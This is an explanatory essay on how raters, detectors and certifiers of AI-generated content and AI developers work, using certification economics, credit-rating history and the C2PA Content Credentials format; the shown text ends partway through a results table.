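# Raters, detectors and certifiers of AI content and AI developers: one standard or many?

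## What AI raters, detectors and certifiers do

AI raters, detectors and certifiers report on things most people cannot check for themselves: whether AI made a picture or a text, how an AI system behaves, and whether the company that built it manages its risks. They act as intermediaries between sellers and users, and many are private. Some publish grades, some sell software that scans images or essays, and some compare a company's practices with a written list of requirements and issue a certificate. For some of these jobs, one standard has become the norm, while for others several compete. Regulators and large buyers often have the deciding influence.

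Picture editors are among the people who need such help. The German news magazine *Der Spiegel* removed several images from its Iran coverage after concluding that AI had most likely generated or altered them, according to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*. The images came from the agency SalamPix. The forensics company Neuramancer examined five images and classed three as likely AI-made, including an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier. The Dutch agency ANP had already blocked about 1,000 SalamPix pictures, The Decoder reported, and three German agencies then did the same. The German international broadcaster DW had also used SalamPix images, which its editor-in-chief called a mistake. Agencies have sent DW an average of 140,000 images a day since the start of 2026.

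Looking closely at an image is often not enough to tell whether AI made it. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to tell real photographs from Midjourney images, and they were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Pavão had deliberately chosen difficult images. People did far better on portraits from two other generators. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that they were right on 84.7% of the AI portraits and 85.7% of the real ones. Accuracy therefore depends a good deal on the images, though *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), a review of such experiments, finds that it often falls towards chance as generators improve. Even the higher accuracy would be of little use at DW's volume. If staff wrongly doubted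 14.3% of genuine photographs, as people in the portrait experiment did, and nearly all of the 140,000 were genuine, they would flag about 20,000 genuine photographs every day. The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that a checker wrongly flags as AI-made, and it matters for software as much as for people.

A hospital buying an AI system cannot find its faults just by looking at it. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates from a survey of 2,203 hospitals that 81% used AI in 2025. Of those, 88% had tools from an outside developer other than the supplier of their patient-record software. Many hospitals do not test what they buy. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, cites a study of hospitals with predictive models in which 61% checked accuracy locally and 44% checked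 for bias. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* lists another survey with higher figures, 70.7% and 56.9%. In both surveys, more than a quarter of the hospitals made no accuracy check.

Outside testing can show that a model performs worse than advertised. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes a model sold by Epic, the leading US supplier of patient-record software, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outsiders tested it, the model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, far below its advertised performance.

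### The market for lemons

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), titled after American slang for bad cars, is the classic account of what happens when sellers know more than buyers. In Akerlof's example, put into dollars, owners value their used cars at anything from nothing to $2,000, spread evenly, and a buyer would value any given car at 50% more than its owner does. Every car ought to change hands, because a car worth $1,000 to its owner is worth $1,500 to a buyer, but only the owner knows how good the car is.

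At a price of $1,000, owners whose cars are worth more than that to them keep them. The cars still on offer are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. If the price drops to $750, owners of cars worth more than $750 keep theirs too. The average falls to $375, and a buyer would pay at most about $560. The same thing happens at any price, because the average car on offer is always worth only three quarters of the asking price to a buyer. No cars sell, and buyers and sellers miss out on a gain of $500 per car that they could have shared.

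In Akerlof's model, trade resumes if neither side knows the quality of a particular car, because the damage comes from one side knowing more than the other. The lemons story fits the hospital only in part. A vendor knows its own test results and the hospital does not, which is Akerlof's case. But neither may know how the AI model will perform on this hospital's patients until somebody measures it, and in that case an intermediary has to produce the knowledge and cannot just pass it on.

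The market for hospital AI has not collapsed either, as the 81% shows. A milder version of the argument seems more plausible, in which careful developers sell their products but cannot charge more for the care. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) makes this case, citing a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. In the survey, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small and the paper sets out to argue for certification, so this shows little beyond the fact that some investors feel unable to judge the risks.

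Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that good developers don't publish the evidence because a firm that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, opposing lawyers and competitors a list of them, while a firm that keeps quiet avoids that risk. Outsiders also have little reason to believe a disclosure that nobody has verified.

Akerlof listed several institutions that narrow the gap: guarantees, brand names, restaurant and hotel chains, licences for doctors, and certificates of skill. He also warned that power can concentrate in the private bodies that may arise to close the gap, because they are by nature few and large, and this warning applies directly to AI.

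### Kinds of intermediary

A marking scheme attaches information to content when somebody makes or edits it. This may be a signed record of where the item came from and how it changed, as in Content Credentials, the format of the industry coalition C2PA. It may also be a watermark, a hidden signal that a matching detector can read, such as Google's SynthID. Other detectors need no mark and estimate from the content itself whether AI made it, as Neuramancer did with the SalamPix pictures.

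A rater publishes a grade, score or rank, often without the consent of the company concerned. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, grades frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. An auditor gathers records and other evidence and reports how far an organisation or system meets stated requirements. BABL AI, for example, audits algorithms. A certifier also checks against written criteria, but issues a certificate to those that pass. The US firm Schellman issues certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Accreditation bodies formally confirm that certifiers are competent. ANAB, a US accreditation body, has accredited Schellman.

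People use these words loosely, but the distinctions matter. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, separates testing from the statement that follows it. A test produces data, which someone must then review before stating that the product meets the requirements. That statement is a supplier's declaration if the maker issues it, and a certification only if an independent body does. The scheme's owner, who sets the rules for the whole procedure, may be yet another party, such as a government, a trade association or a purchasing agency.

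"ISO certified" is another common mistake. ISO, the international standards organisation, writes standards but does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with them. It also says that accreditation is not compulsory, so a company can hold a certificate from a certifier that no higher body has examined.

### Claims about content and claims about developers

The editor wants to know whether AI made a particular item of content, while the hospital wants to know whether an AI system works and whether its developer looks after it properly.

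Whether a picture is AI-generated and whether its developer meets a standard are separate questions. Even if a developer holds every available certificate, those certificates don't help an editor recognise the synthetic pictures its image generator produces. A mark may correctly identify the generator behind a picture even though the company that built it never tested it for anything.

Claims about whether content is AI-made also don't establish whether it is truthful, since a genuine photograph can carry a false caption and an AI drawing can illustrate a true story. Some images don't fit either "real" or "AI-made" well. The *Tehran Times* published what it presented as a satellite image of a wrecked US radar installation in Qatar, and The Decoder describes it as a Google Earth image that someone had manipulated with AI.

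Claims about developers divide further into claims about how an organisation works and claims about how its system behaves. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) gives the example of a company with excellent governance documents that still deploys a hiring model with biased results. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit would not catch the bias, because it examines the company's management process. An auditor can't test the claim that "the system is fair", so catching the bias requires a more precise claim, such as that selection rates across demographic groups stay within a stated tolerance.

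Such criteria are scarce. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation algorithms. Brown reports that the auditors handled procedure well but found few criteria for judging what the algorithms actually did, so each firm had to build its own. Brown's company, BABL AI, lobbied for the auditing framework that the EU adopted, which is a reason to discount his praise for it. His admission that criteria are scarce is more convincing because it counts against his own trade. It also fits the evidence that the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation gathered from experts in fields such as aerospace, cybersecurity and medical devices. The Centre's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification is consistently one of the last tools to mature, because standards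 and assessment methods have to develop first.

An AI system can also change after it is checked, as can its users and the data it receives, whereas a photograph's origin is fixed, though perhaps hard to establish. A pass therefore describes the system only as it was on the day of the check. Certifiers in other trades deal with this by repeating some or all of the checks at intervals to keep the certificate valid, a practice Carnahan and Phelps call surveillance.

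### The four parts of a standard

People who ask whether a field has "one standard" may mean any of four things: the written standard, which sets out the requirements or the technical format; the issuers, who apply it and give out marks or certificates; the body that approves the issuers; or the place where the user sees the result, such as a label on a box, a public register or a phone screen. A field can have one or several of each, independently of the others.

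Electrical safety marks in the United States show how different organisations can do different parts of the work. The workplace-safety agency OSHA requires certification for 39 types of product, including many kinds of electrical equipment, when employers use them at work. Private laboratories that OSHA has recognised, called Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories (NRTLs), certify the products. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants* explains the programme.

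OSHA does not write the tests. For one class of electrical equipment in hazardous locations, the written standard is UL 121201. OSHA removed an older standard with the same title, ISA 12.12.01, from its list in February 2026 after the publisher withdrew it. OSHA's *Modification to the List of Appropriate NRTL Program Test Standards* (2026) lists seven laboratories that may certify to the single remaining standard. One of them, UL LLC, shares its name with the standard but competes with the other six. OSHA treats all laboratories recognized for the same standard as capable of doing the work and does not rank them.

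OSHA itself approves the laboratories, but states that run their own workplace-safety programmes may set up their own recognition of laboratories, valid only within that state's programme. The result appears on the product as a mark. Each laboratory has its own registered mark, according to OSHA, and the agency prescribes no common one. Europe's CE mark, by contrast, looks the same on every product, but it records the manufacturer's own declaration, and OSHA does not accept it as a substitute for a laboratory's mark.

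The legal duty in this arrangement falls on employers. OSHA has no authority to make manufacturers have their products certified, but they do so because their customers may need certified equipment. A rule about buyers is therefore enough to create a market for certification. A standard that nearly everyone follows without a legal requirement is a de facto standard. Such standards often spread through a network effect, in which each user gains when others use the same standard. Economists call a manufacturer's use of two laboratories' marks at once multi-homing, and it becomes less necessary if one mark satisfies every customer.

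For a photograph with Content Credentials, the written standard is the format of the signed data, and the issuers are the companies whose certificates are used to sign it. The approving body is whoever keeps the trust list of certificate issuers that checking software will accept. The result appears, if at all, on the website or app where someone views the picture.

Approval can have more than one level. Two international organisations used to coordinate the world's accreditation bodies, one mainly for laboratories and one for certifiers. Global ACI announced in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026) that it had taken over the work of both on 1 January 2026. Companies still have a choice of certifiers, and ISO advises them to compare several before choosing one.

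### Who pays

The party being examined often pays for the examination. Economists call this issuer-pays because bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Manufacturers of electrical equipment also pay for their own testing, after asking one or more laboratories for a price, and the laboratories pay OSHA fees for recognition. The buyer may pay instead, as when a hospital hires an evaluator or a publisher subscribes to a detector. A platform that labels AI images for its users may cover the cost itself. Governments also provide money, and Brown notes that the UK has committed £11 million through an AI Assurance Innovation Fund. Donors pay for some public ratings, including those of the Future of Life Institute.

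The party that pays for an assessment may not be the one that relies on it. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work that Brown describes, a regulator, the company under audit or a third party may commission an audit, and the people who will rely on the report have a separate role. A hospital, for example, may rely on a report that its vendor commissioned.

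## When one certifier wins and when several last

A vendor that commissions a report for hospitals to rely on must first pick someone to write it, and some trades offer far more choice than others. Three agencies issue most of the world's credit ratings, while the Ecolabel Index, a website that tracks environmental labels, listed 410 of them in the early 2010s. Economists can explain both outcomes, but their models differ on which is better for the people who rely on the verdict.

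### Why one may win

A widely recognised mark is worth more to the seller who carries it. Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) showed that in markets with this kind of network effect, expectations alone can determine which standard wins. If most people expect a standard to become common, they join it and it does, but the same standard could fail if they expected something else.

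Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) adds the effect of chance. Suppose two marks, A and B, compete for publishers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the publishers initially value A 10 points more than B, and the other half value B 10 points more than A. Each earlier adopter of a mark adds 1 point to its value. At first everyone picks their favourite, but once either mark is 11 adopters ahead, every later publisher chooses it, even those who would otherwise prefer the other. One mark will eventually get this far ahead, after 121 arrivals on average. If earlier adopters added nothing to a mark's value, both marks would survive.

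Fixed costs also favour a single certifier. Suppose it costs $2 million to develop a test for AI models and $10,000 to run it on each one. A single certifier with 200 clients spends $20,000 per client. Four certifiers, each with its own test and 50 clients, spend $50,000 per client. Certifiers can avoid much of this cost by sharing a written standard, as the seven US laboratories that test to UL 121201 do.

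Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, finds a less obvious reason for concentration: a certifier with more business has more to lose by taking a bribe. In the model, one seller arrives in each period with an item whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer who knew the quality would pay that amount. Only the seller knows it, so without a certifier every item sells for the average, 1/2.

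Now an honest certifier offers to measure quality exactly and publish the result for a fee of 1/4. Sellers with items above 1/2 accept, and the others do better without a certificate. Buyers realise that the uncertified items are the worse half, so they pay 1/4 for them. A seller with an item of exactly 1/2 ends up with 1/4 either way. If measuring costs nothing, this is the most profitable fee. Half the sellers pay it, so the certifier earns 1/8 per period on average.

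A seller with a worthless item would pay up to 3/4 for a false certificate of perfect quality, because the item would then sell for 1 instead of 1/4. Buyers discover the lie once they use the item, and they never trust that certifier again. The certifier therefore weighs a bribe of 3/4 now against earning 1/8 in every later period. Staying honest is worthwhile only if the certifier values a dollar in the next period at 6/7 of a dollar today (about 86 cents) or more. If two certifiers split the business equally at the same fee, each earns 1/16 per period but faces the same bribe, so the minimum rises to 12/13 (about 92 cents).

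Several certifiers can sometimes stay honest too, but they need a higher fee than a single one would, and competition pushes fees down. Strausz concludes that price competition leaves one honest certifier, charging the lowest fee that keeps it honest. A fee below that is therefore a reason for buyers to doubt the certificate.

The same reasoning explains why sellers hire an outsider. If ten sellers take turns, each waits ten periods for its next sale and would have to value a dollar in the next period at 96 cents or more to keep its promises. The certifier gets business from all ten but can take a bribe from only one at a time.

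All this depends on buyers finding out about false certificates. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026), a paper on firms that audit and certify AI, lists reasons reputation may fail to keep such firms honest. Buyers often can't tell afterwards that a certifier did a poor job. One client's fees may matter more to the firm than everyone else's trust. A firm or employee with little future in the business has little reason to protect a reputation.

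After the accounting firm Andersen approved Enron's false accounts, the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 separated auditing from consulting. Strausz warns that this could make auditors easier to corrupt, because an honest auditor then has less future income to lose. Langenbucher describes the opposite worry, that auditors are most tempted to please management when they earn consulting fees from it. Both could be right, because the risk of losing consulting income after a scandal gives auditors a reason to be honest, while a client's power to withdraw that income after a critical report gives them a reason not to be.

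### Why several may last

Rival labels have certified forests since the 1990s. *Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) recounts how a coalition that included Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund started the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. A year later the American Forest and Paper Association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which gave timber companies more flexibility. In 2005 campaigners took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* calling the industry's label greenwashing. Both labels survived, and by 2012 the FSC had certified 143 million hectares worldwide, while the industry's label and its allies had certified 232 million.

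Fischer and Lyon explain this with a model in which some companies can become greener more cheaply than others. Consumers pay more for greener products, but each further improvement adds less to the price. A campaign group sets its standard to maximise total improvement, while a trade association sets its own to maximise industry profits.

In the worked example, the campaign group on its own sets a standard of 9, and 15.6% of companies meet it. When the trade association adds a label with a standard of about 1.5, the campaign group keeps its standard but loses nearly half its companies. The strict label is then carried by 8.4% of companies and the easy one by 42.3%. More than three times as many companies have a label, but the total improvement, calculated by multiplying each standard by the share of companies that carry its label, stays at about 1.40. Companies that switch to the easier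 label improve less than before, which offsets the gains from newly labelled companies. With different assumptions about costs, a second label can leave the environment worse off.

Consumers in this model understand both labels perfectly. The easy label survives because it suits companies for which the strict one costs too much. Competition also makes the easy label easier to earn, because the trade association would have set a standard of about 2.2 if it were the only certifier.

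Other models of competing labels give different results. *Social Labeling by Competing NGOs* finds that when the number of campaign groups is fixed, they push each other's standards up, but that new labels push standards down. In *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabels*, the trade association's label is the stricter one. *Inefficient NGO labels* finds that broad labels for "sustainability" can coexist with narrow ones for "bird-friendliness", and that an established group may narrow its own label to keep rivals out. The forest example shows that an easier label can last, but it doesn't show that industry labels are always the easier ones.

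Several marks can also last because sellers can carry more than one. Suppose 60 of a company's customers insist on mark X and 40 on mark Y, and each customer brings in $1,000 of profit. If Y costs $15,000, the company buys both marks, because the 40 customers bring in $40,000. If Y costs $50,000, the company buys only X. Y then becomes a little less familiar to everyone else, and the network effect starts to work against it.

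A seller who needs only one mark can look for a sympathetic certifier. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) studies this choice, with standard-setting organisations as a main example. Some favour the companies that sponsor a technology, and others favour its users. Approval from a friendly organisation is less convincing, so the sponsor of a weak technology may have to go to a tougher one and make concessions to users.

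Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, found that organisations friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions and that sponsors tended to bring them higher-quality standards, both of which fit the model. Choosing an easy certifier is therefore weak evidence of a bad product, since the product may have been good enough to win users without a hard test.

### Certificates that reveal almost nothing

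*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) found that a monopoly certifier may reveal very little and still take a large share of the gains from trade. The argument holds in the earlier example, where quality lies between 0 and 1 and only the seller knows it.

Suppose the certifier sells a certificate that confirms only that it has examined the item, for a fee just under 1/2. Buyers can see who has one. If every seller buys it, the certificate carries no information about quality, so certified items sell for the average, 1/2. But buyers assume an item without a certificate is worthless and offer nothing for it. So every seller pays almost 1/2 to sell for 1/2, and keeps almost nothing. The certifier earns nearly 1/2 per item, about four times the 1/8 it would earn by publishing exact measurements at a flat fee.

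Buyers lose nothing on average, but they don't learn anything. If some items are so bad that nobody should sell them, the certificate has to exclude them, so Lizzeri's certifier reveals only whether quality is above a minimal standard.

The scheme works only if buyers are suspicious of items without a certificate. If they expected nobody to get one, an uncertified item could still sell for 1/2, and the certifier would earn nothing. The seller must also know the item's quality. Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues (2020), in *How to Sell Hard Information*, point out that Lizzeri's certifier would earn nothing from sellers who know no more than buyers do, because refusing a test would then reveal nothing about the item. An AI vendor is in this position if it has no idea how its model will perform at a particular hospital.

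The flat fee also matters. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier can reveal everything and earn just as much if its fee depends on the result. In the example, it would measure each item, charge a fee equal to the item's quality and collect 1/2 on average. With a flat fee of 1/2, it can't reveal everything, because owners of poor items would refuse to pay for a certificate that showed their items were poor. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, US reformers wanted credit rating agencies to charge flat fees so that the agencies would earn nothing extra from generous grades. In Pollrich and Strausz's model, however, flat fees lead a profit-seeking certifier to reveal less.

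A rival can undo the monopolist's scheme. Suppose a second certifier offers exact measurements for a tiny fee, and the monopolist cuts its own fee to almost nothing to keep its clients. Sellers with items worth more than 1/2 switch anyway, because their items now sell for their true value instead of the average. The items that still carry the uninformative certificate then average 1/4, so sellers with items worth more than 1/4 switch too. The average falls to 1/8, and this continues until almost every seller has published their item's quality. Lizzeri concludes that competition among certifiers can, but need not, lead to full disclosure.

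Sometimes even a monopolist does best by revealing everything. Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel (2026), in *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit*, imagine an engineer who sells reports on whether a plot of land is stable enough for a house. Stable land is worth 1 and unstable land is worth 0. Neither the owner nor the builders know whether the land is stable, but they all put the chance at 3/4. Builders can't see whether the owner has bought a report. If they assume the owner hasn't, they offer 3/4. The owner could then secretly buy the report and show it only if it finds the land stable. This would raise the price from 3/4 to 1 with probability 3/4, an average gain of 3/16. An engineer who charges just under 3/16 can therefore count on a sale.

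The engineer can earn more by selling two reports, one on sinkholes and one on how compact the soil is, where the land is stable if either report is good. If each report is priced at just under 1/8, the owner always wants both, and the engineer earns nearly 1/4. Together the two reports show exactly whether the land is stable. Dividing the same information among more reports raises the engineer's guaranteed income further. For assets that can take many values instead of two, the most profitable schemes come ever closer to revealing the true value as the number of reports grows.

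### Shopping for the best grade

When sellers can shop for ratings, more competition among raters can leave buyers knowing less. Suppose half of all products are good. Raters always give a good product a good grade, but they also give a bad product a good grade half the time, and their mistakes are independent. If a seller can ask *k* raters, a bad product gets at least one good grade with probability 1 − (1/2)^*k*. The table shows how this affects what a buyer can infer from a good grade.

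| Raters | Chance that a bad product gets at least one good grade | Share of good products if sellers show only their best grade | Share of good products among those with all good grades, if sellers must show every grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 75% | 57% | 80% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 53% | 89% |
| 5 | 97% | 51% | 97% |

When a seller can choose which of five raters' grades to show, a good grade barely raises a buyer's confidence above 50%, the share of products that are good to begin with. If the seller had to show every grade, the buyer would be 97% sure whether the product is good.

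*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market in which bond issuers can shop for ratings. An agency shows its report to the issuer first, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors take this into account, while others, who might be pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how the bonds turn out, trust ratings at face value. In a broad range of cases, two agencies serve the market worse than one, because the issuer has a second chance to get a rating that will impress the trusting investors. In an extension where agencies can build a reputation over two periods, one agency is always better.

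Agencies in this model may also inflate their grades. They do it more for important clients and in boom times, when more investors are trusting and fewer defaults expose bad ratings. In a sample of US deals backed by subprime mortgages, 12 of the agencies' clients, the arrangers of the deals, accounted for 80% of the business.

Bolton and colleagues credit Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) with showing that issuers' shopping for ratings can mislead investors even if every agency is honest, and that noisier information gives issuers more room to shop. In the model of *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), the certifier also prefers more noise, and noisy ratings can remain in wide use. The paper mentions ratings of companies' environmental and social records, on which raters often disagree.

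Lizzeri and the shopping models reach opposite conclusions about competition because they make different assumptions about bad results. In Lizzeri's model, buyers can see who has taken a test, sellers can't hide the result, and buyers treat a missing certificate as a bad sign. In the shopping models, sellers can hide a bad grade, and some buyers never wonder why it is missing. Precision also matters, because if every certifier measures quality exactly, a second opinion will match the first, whereas noisy raters give a bad product several chances at a good grade.

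Bolton and colleagues use their model to assess a plan by Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, under which issuers would pay the three main agencies up front, whatever the rating. This removes the agencies' reason to inflate grades, but issuers could still shop for the best rating, so the rules would also have to require that every rating an issuer requests be made public. Agencies paid regardless of the rating may put less effort into accuracy, so Bolton and colleagues also suggest oversight of the agencies' methods.

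### Many marks through one connection

A market can have several issuers whose marks are compatible if they share a format. Suppose ten platforms might display five marks for AI-made content. If every platform connects to every mark separately, engineers must build and maintain 5 × 10 = 50 connections. If each mark and each platform connects once to a shared format, they need only 5 + 10 = 15. A sixth mark would then need one new connection instead of ten, which makes it much easier for new issuers to enter. Web security certificates already work this way, with many issuers and one format that every browser can read.

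Compatibility gives users most of the convenience of a single standard while issuers still compete. Large companies may resist it. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with big networks tend to oppose compatibility, while firms with small ones tend to favour it.

A shared format also gives power to whoever decides which issuers may use it. Somebody has to decide, because if every issuer's results look the same on the screen, users can't tell a strict issuer from a lax one, and sellers have an incentive to choose the most lenient. OSHA guards against lax issuers of electrical safety marks by checking laboratories before they may certify anything.

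### The test of credit ratings

Credit rating agencies sold their ratings to investors until the early 1970s, when they began to charge the bond issuers instead. The economist Lawrence White has suggested several reasons, among them the photocopier, which let investors share ratings without paying for them.

In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a category of agencies called Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations. Congress, local governments and other regulators then used the category in their own rules, so many investors needed ratings from an SEC-recognised agency. According to Bolton and colleagues, the category began with seven firms and shrank through mergers to Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch. The SEC admitted no new firm until 2003, and White called the result an "absolute barrier to entry".

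The barrier explains only part of the concentration. The SEC recognised several more agencies from 2003 onwards, and a 2006 law made recognition easier to get, but the three firms still had roughly 95% of outstanding ratings in the early 2020s, according to the SEC's annual reports. Investors know the big agencies' scales, and many funds' own rules mention those agencies by name, so an issuer gains little from an unfamiliar rating. Smaller agencies do better in specialised fields, as A.M. Best does with insurers. Issuers often buy more than one rating for the same bond, which has left room for three large agencies instead of one.

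Strausz's argument suggests that such profitable firms should have guarded their reputations. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006, so it had a lot of future business to lose. Yet from 2007 the agencies had to downgrade many mortgage-based securities they had rated highly. In April 2007 an analyst at one of the main agencies wrote in an e-mail that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The agencies survived the scandal. In Strausz's argument, buyers abandon a certifier once they catch it lying, but many bond investors had to keep using recognised ratings whatever they thought of them. This is probably one reason the fear of losing trust did so little to restrain the agencies.

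More competition may not have helped either. *Reputation and competition* (Becker and Milbourn, 2009) found that as Fitch took a larger share of the corporate bond ratings market, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults. The shopping models predict this pattern, but it is only a correlation. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the data and attributed the pattern to differences between industries.

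Evidence from insurance ratings points the other way. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, in *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (2012), studied S&P's entry into a market where A.M. Best had been the only rater. S&P set a stricter standard for a comparable grade, and the insurers that sought a second rating from it tended to be the stronger ones within each A.M. Best grade. In Lizzeri's model, good sellers likewise pay for a more revealing certificate so that buyers can tell them apart from weaker ones. Together, these studies don't support a general rule that a new rater makes ratings better or worse. It matters whether the newcomer attracts clients by being more lenient or by being stricter.

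Issuer-pays may be partly to blame for the agencies' failures, but charging buyers has drawbacks too. Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that buyers want an inspection most when they are least sure about quality, so a certifier paid by buyers profits from keeping them unsure. They conclude that, other things equal, markets are more transparent if sellers pay. This doesn't settle who should choose the certifier, and in Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more accurately once the factories no longer chose or paid them.

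### Seals that attract the wrong sellers

Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) used independent data on website safety, such as spam and unwanted software, to assess sites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer. These sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without the seal, the reverse of Strausz's result, in which certified items are the better half of the market. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly better than average.

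Edelman attributes this to TRUSTe issuing seals without much checking. Customers can use a seal to tell good sellers from bad ones only if it is harder for the bad ones to get. A famous retailer gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site gains more and can get one just as easily if nobody looks closely.

Checks that measure quality can also give sellers a reason to improve it. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, analyse sellers who choose their products' quality. With a certifier, sellers choose higher quality than they would without one, but lower than if buyers could see the quality for themselves.

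### What to look for in the AI cases

Whether a developer can hide a bad result matters more than the number of certifiers. An AI developer that can commission five evaluations and publish only the best one is like a bond issuer shopping for a rating, and more evaluators would make its published result less informative. If it has to publish all five, extra evaluators help the buyer. Buyers must also notice when a result is missing. A hospital with a procurement team may ask why a vendor has no certificate, but someone scrolling past a picture probably won't wonder why it has no label.

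A single written standard is likely where many tools have to read the same mark, such as a label on a picture that moves between platforms. Several standards are more likely to last where buyers want to know different things or a second certificate costs little. For example, an insurer worried about lawsuits and a hospital worried about misdiagnosis have little reason to ask for the same certificate.

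The wording of a rule can determine how much competition remains. A regulator that names particular certifiers may protect them from competition for decades, as the SEC did. If the regulator instead names a written standard and accepts any competent body that tests against it, as OSHA does, certifiers can still compete on price and speed. They may also compete on leniency unless somebody checks their work.

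Reputation can keep a certifier honest only if its mistakes come to light and its users can switch to another. If a detector flags a photographer's genuine picture as AI-generated, the photographer can produce the original file and embarrass the company that sold the detector. But if an auditor wrongly approves a frontier developer's precautions against a rare disaster, the mistake may go unnoticed for years.

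## Content Credentials: one format and the lists of trusted signers

Content Credentials give a photographer stronger evidence that a picture is genuine than the original file does, because a skilled forger can make a file that looks original. The camera signs the picture when taking it, and anyone can check the signature later. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit standards body hosted by the Linux Foundation, writes the format, and most large technology companies back it. People checking a signature also need to know whether to trust the signer, so C2PA and others keep lists of trusted signers.

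### How a credential works

A Content Credential consists of assertions, a claim and a signature (C2PA, 2025). Assertions are statements about the file, for example that a camera created it or that someone cropped it. The specification lists 20 standard types of assertion, two of which every credential must contain: a record of actions such as "created" or "edited", and a hard binding, which ties the credential to one file.

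The hard binding depends on a hash, a number that software calculates from the file's data. C2PA's *FAQs* name SHA-256 as the method, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different number. The chance that an altered picture produces the same number is about 1 in 10^77, so checking software can detect a change by recalculating the hash and comparing it with the one in the credential.

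The claim and the signature prevent a forger from altering the picture and then writing the new hash into the credential. The claim contains the hashes of all the assertions, and the camera signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored inside the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a forger changes one assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If the forger then updates the claim to match, the signature check fails, and only the camera's private key can make a new signature.

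The forger's remaining option is to sign the altered picture with some other key, so the checker needs to know whose key it is. Certificates serve this purpose. A certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a particular holder, such as a certain model of camera. Another authority may have signed the first authority's own certificate. The software follows this chain upwards until it reaches an authority on its trust list or runs out of certificates.

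Certificates usually expire long before people lose interest in the pictures. A time-stamping authority solves this by signing a record that the file and its credential existed at a given moment, so software can accept a signature made while the certificate was valid. C2PA keeps a separate trust list for these authorities. The *Trust lists* page from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-funded group that supplies free tools for the format, compares time-stamping to a notary's service.

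A picture can be misleading even when its credential passes every check. C2PA states that it does not judge whether the recorded history is true. A camera will sign a staged scene just as it signs a real one, and it may sign a photograph of a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks whether the subject was three-dimensional in order to detect photographs of screens.

### One photograph from camera to news site

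Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. The camera records that it captured the scene, along with its model and, if the photographer allows it, the location. It then hashes the picture and signs the claim. There is no phone signal, so the photographer adds the time-stamp that evening, which the format permits as long as the signing certificate has not expired.

An editor at the news agency crops the picture, which changes its hash. If the editing software supports the format, it writes a second credential and signs it with its own certificate. This credential identifies the original as the "parent" of the new version, and records the crop and whether the original passed its check. A reader who has only the cropped version can see that the software checked the original, but can't repeat the check without the original file.

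The news site then makes a smaller copy for phones. Cloudflare, which stores and delivers images for many websites, has a setting that adds this resizing to the picture's history. If the website turns the setting off, Cloudflare discards the credential. Kaye and Dixon (2025) note in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a report for the World Privacy Forum, that Cloudflare had to join C2PA's trust list to add to the history.

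A reader who uploads the picture to a checking site could therefore get several different results. The names in the table come from C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026).

| What happened to the picture | Result | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody altered it after signing, and the signer is on C2PA's list | Trusted | An approved product signed this exact file |
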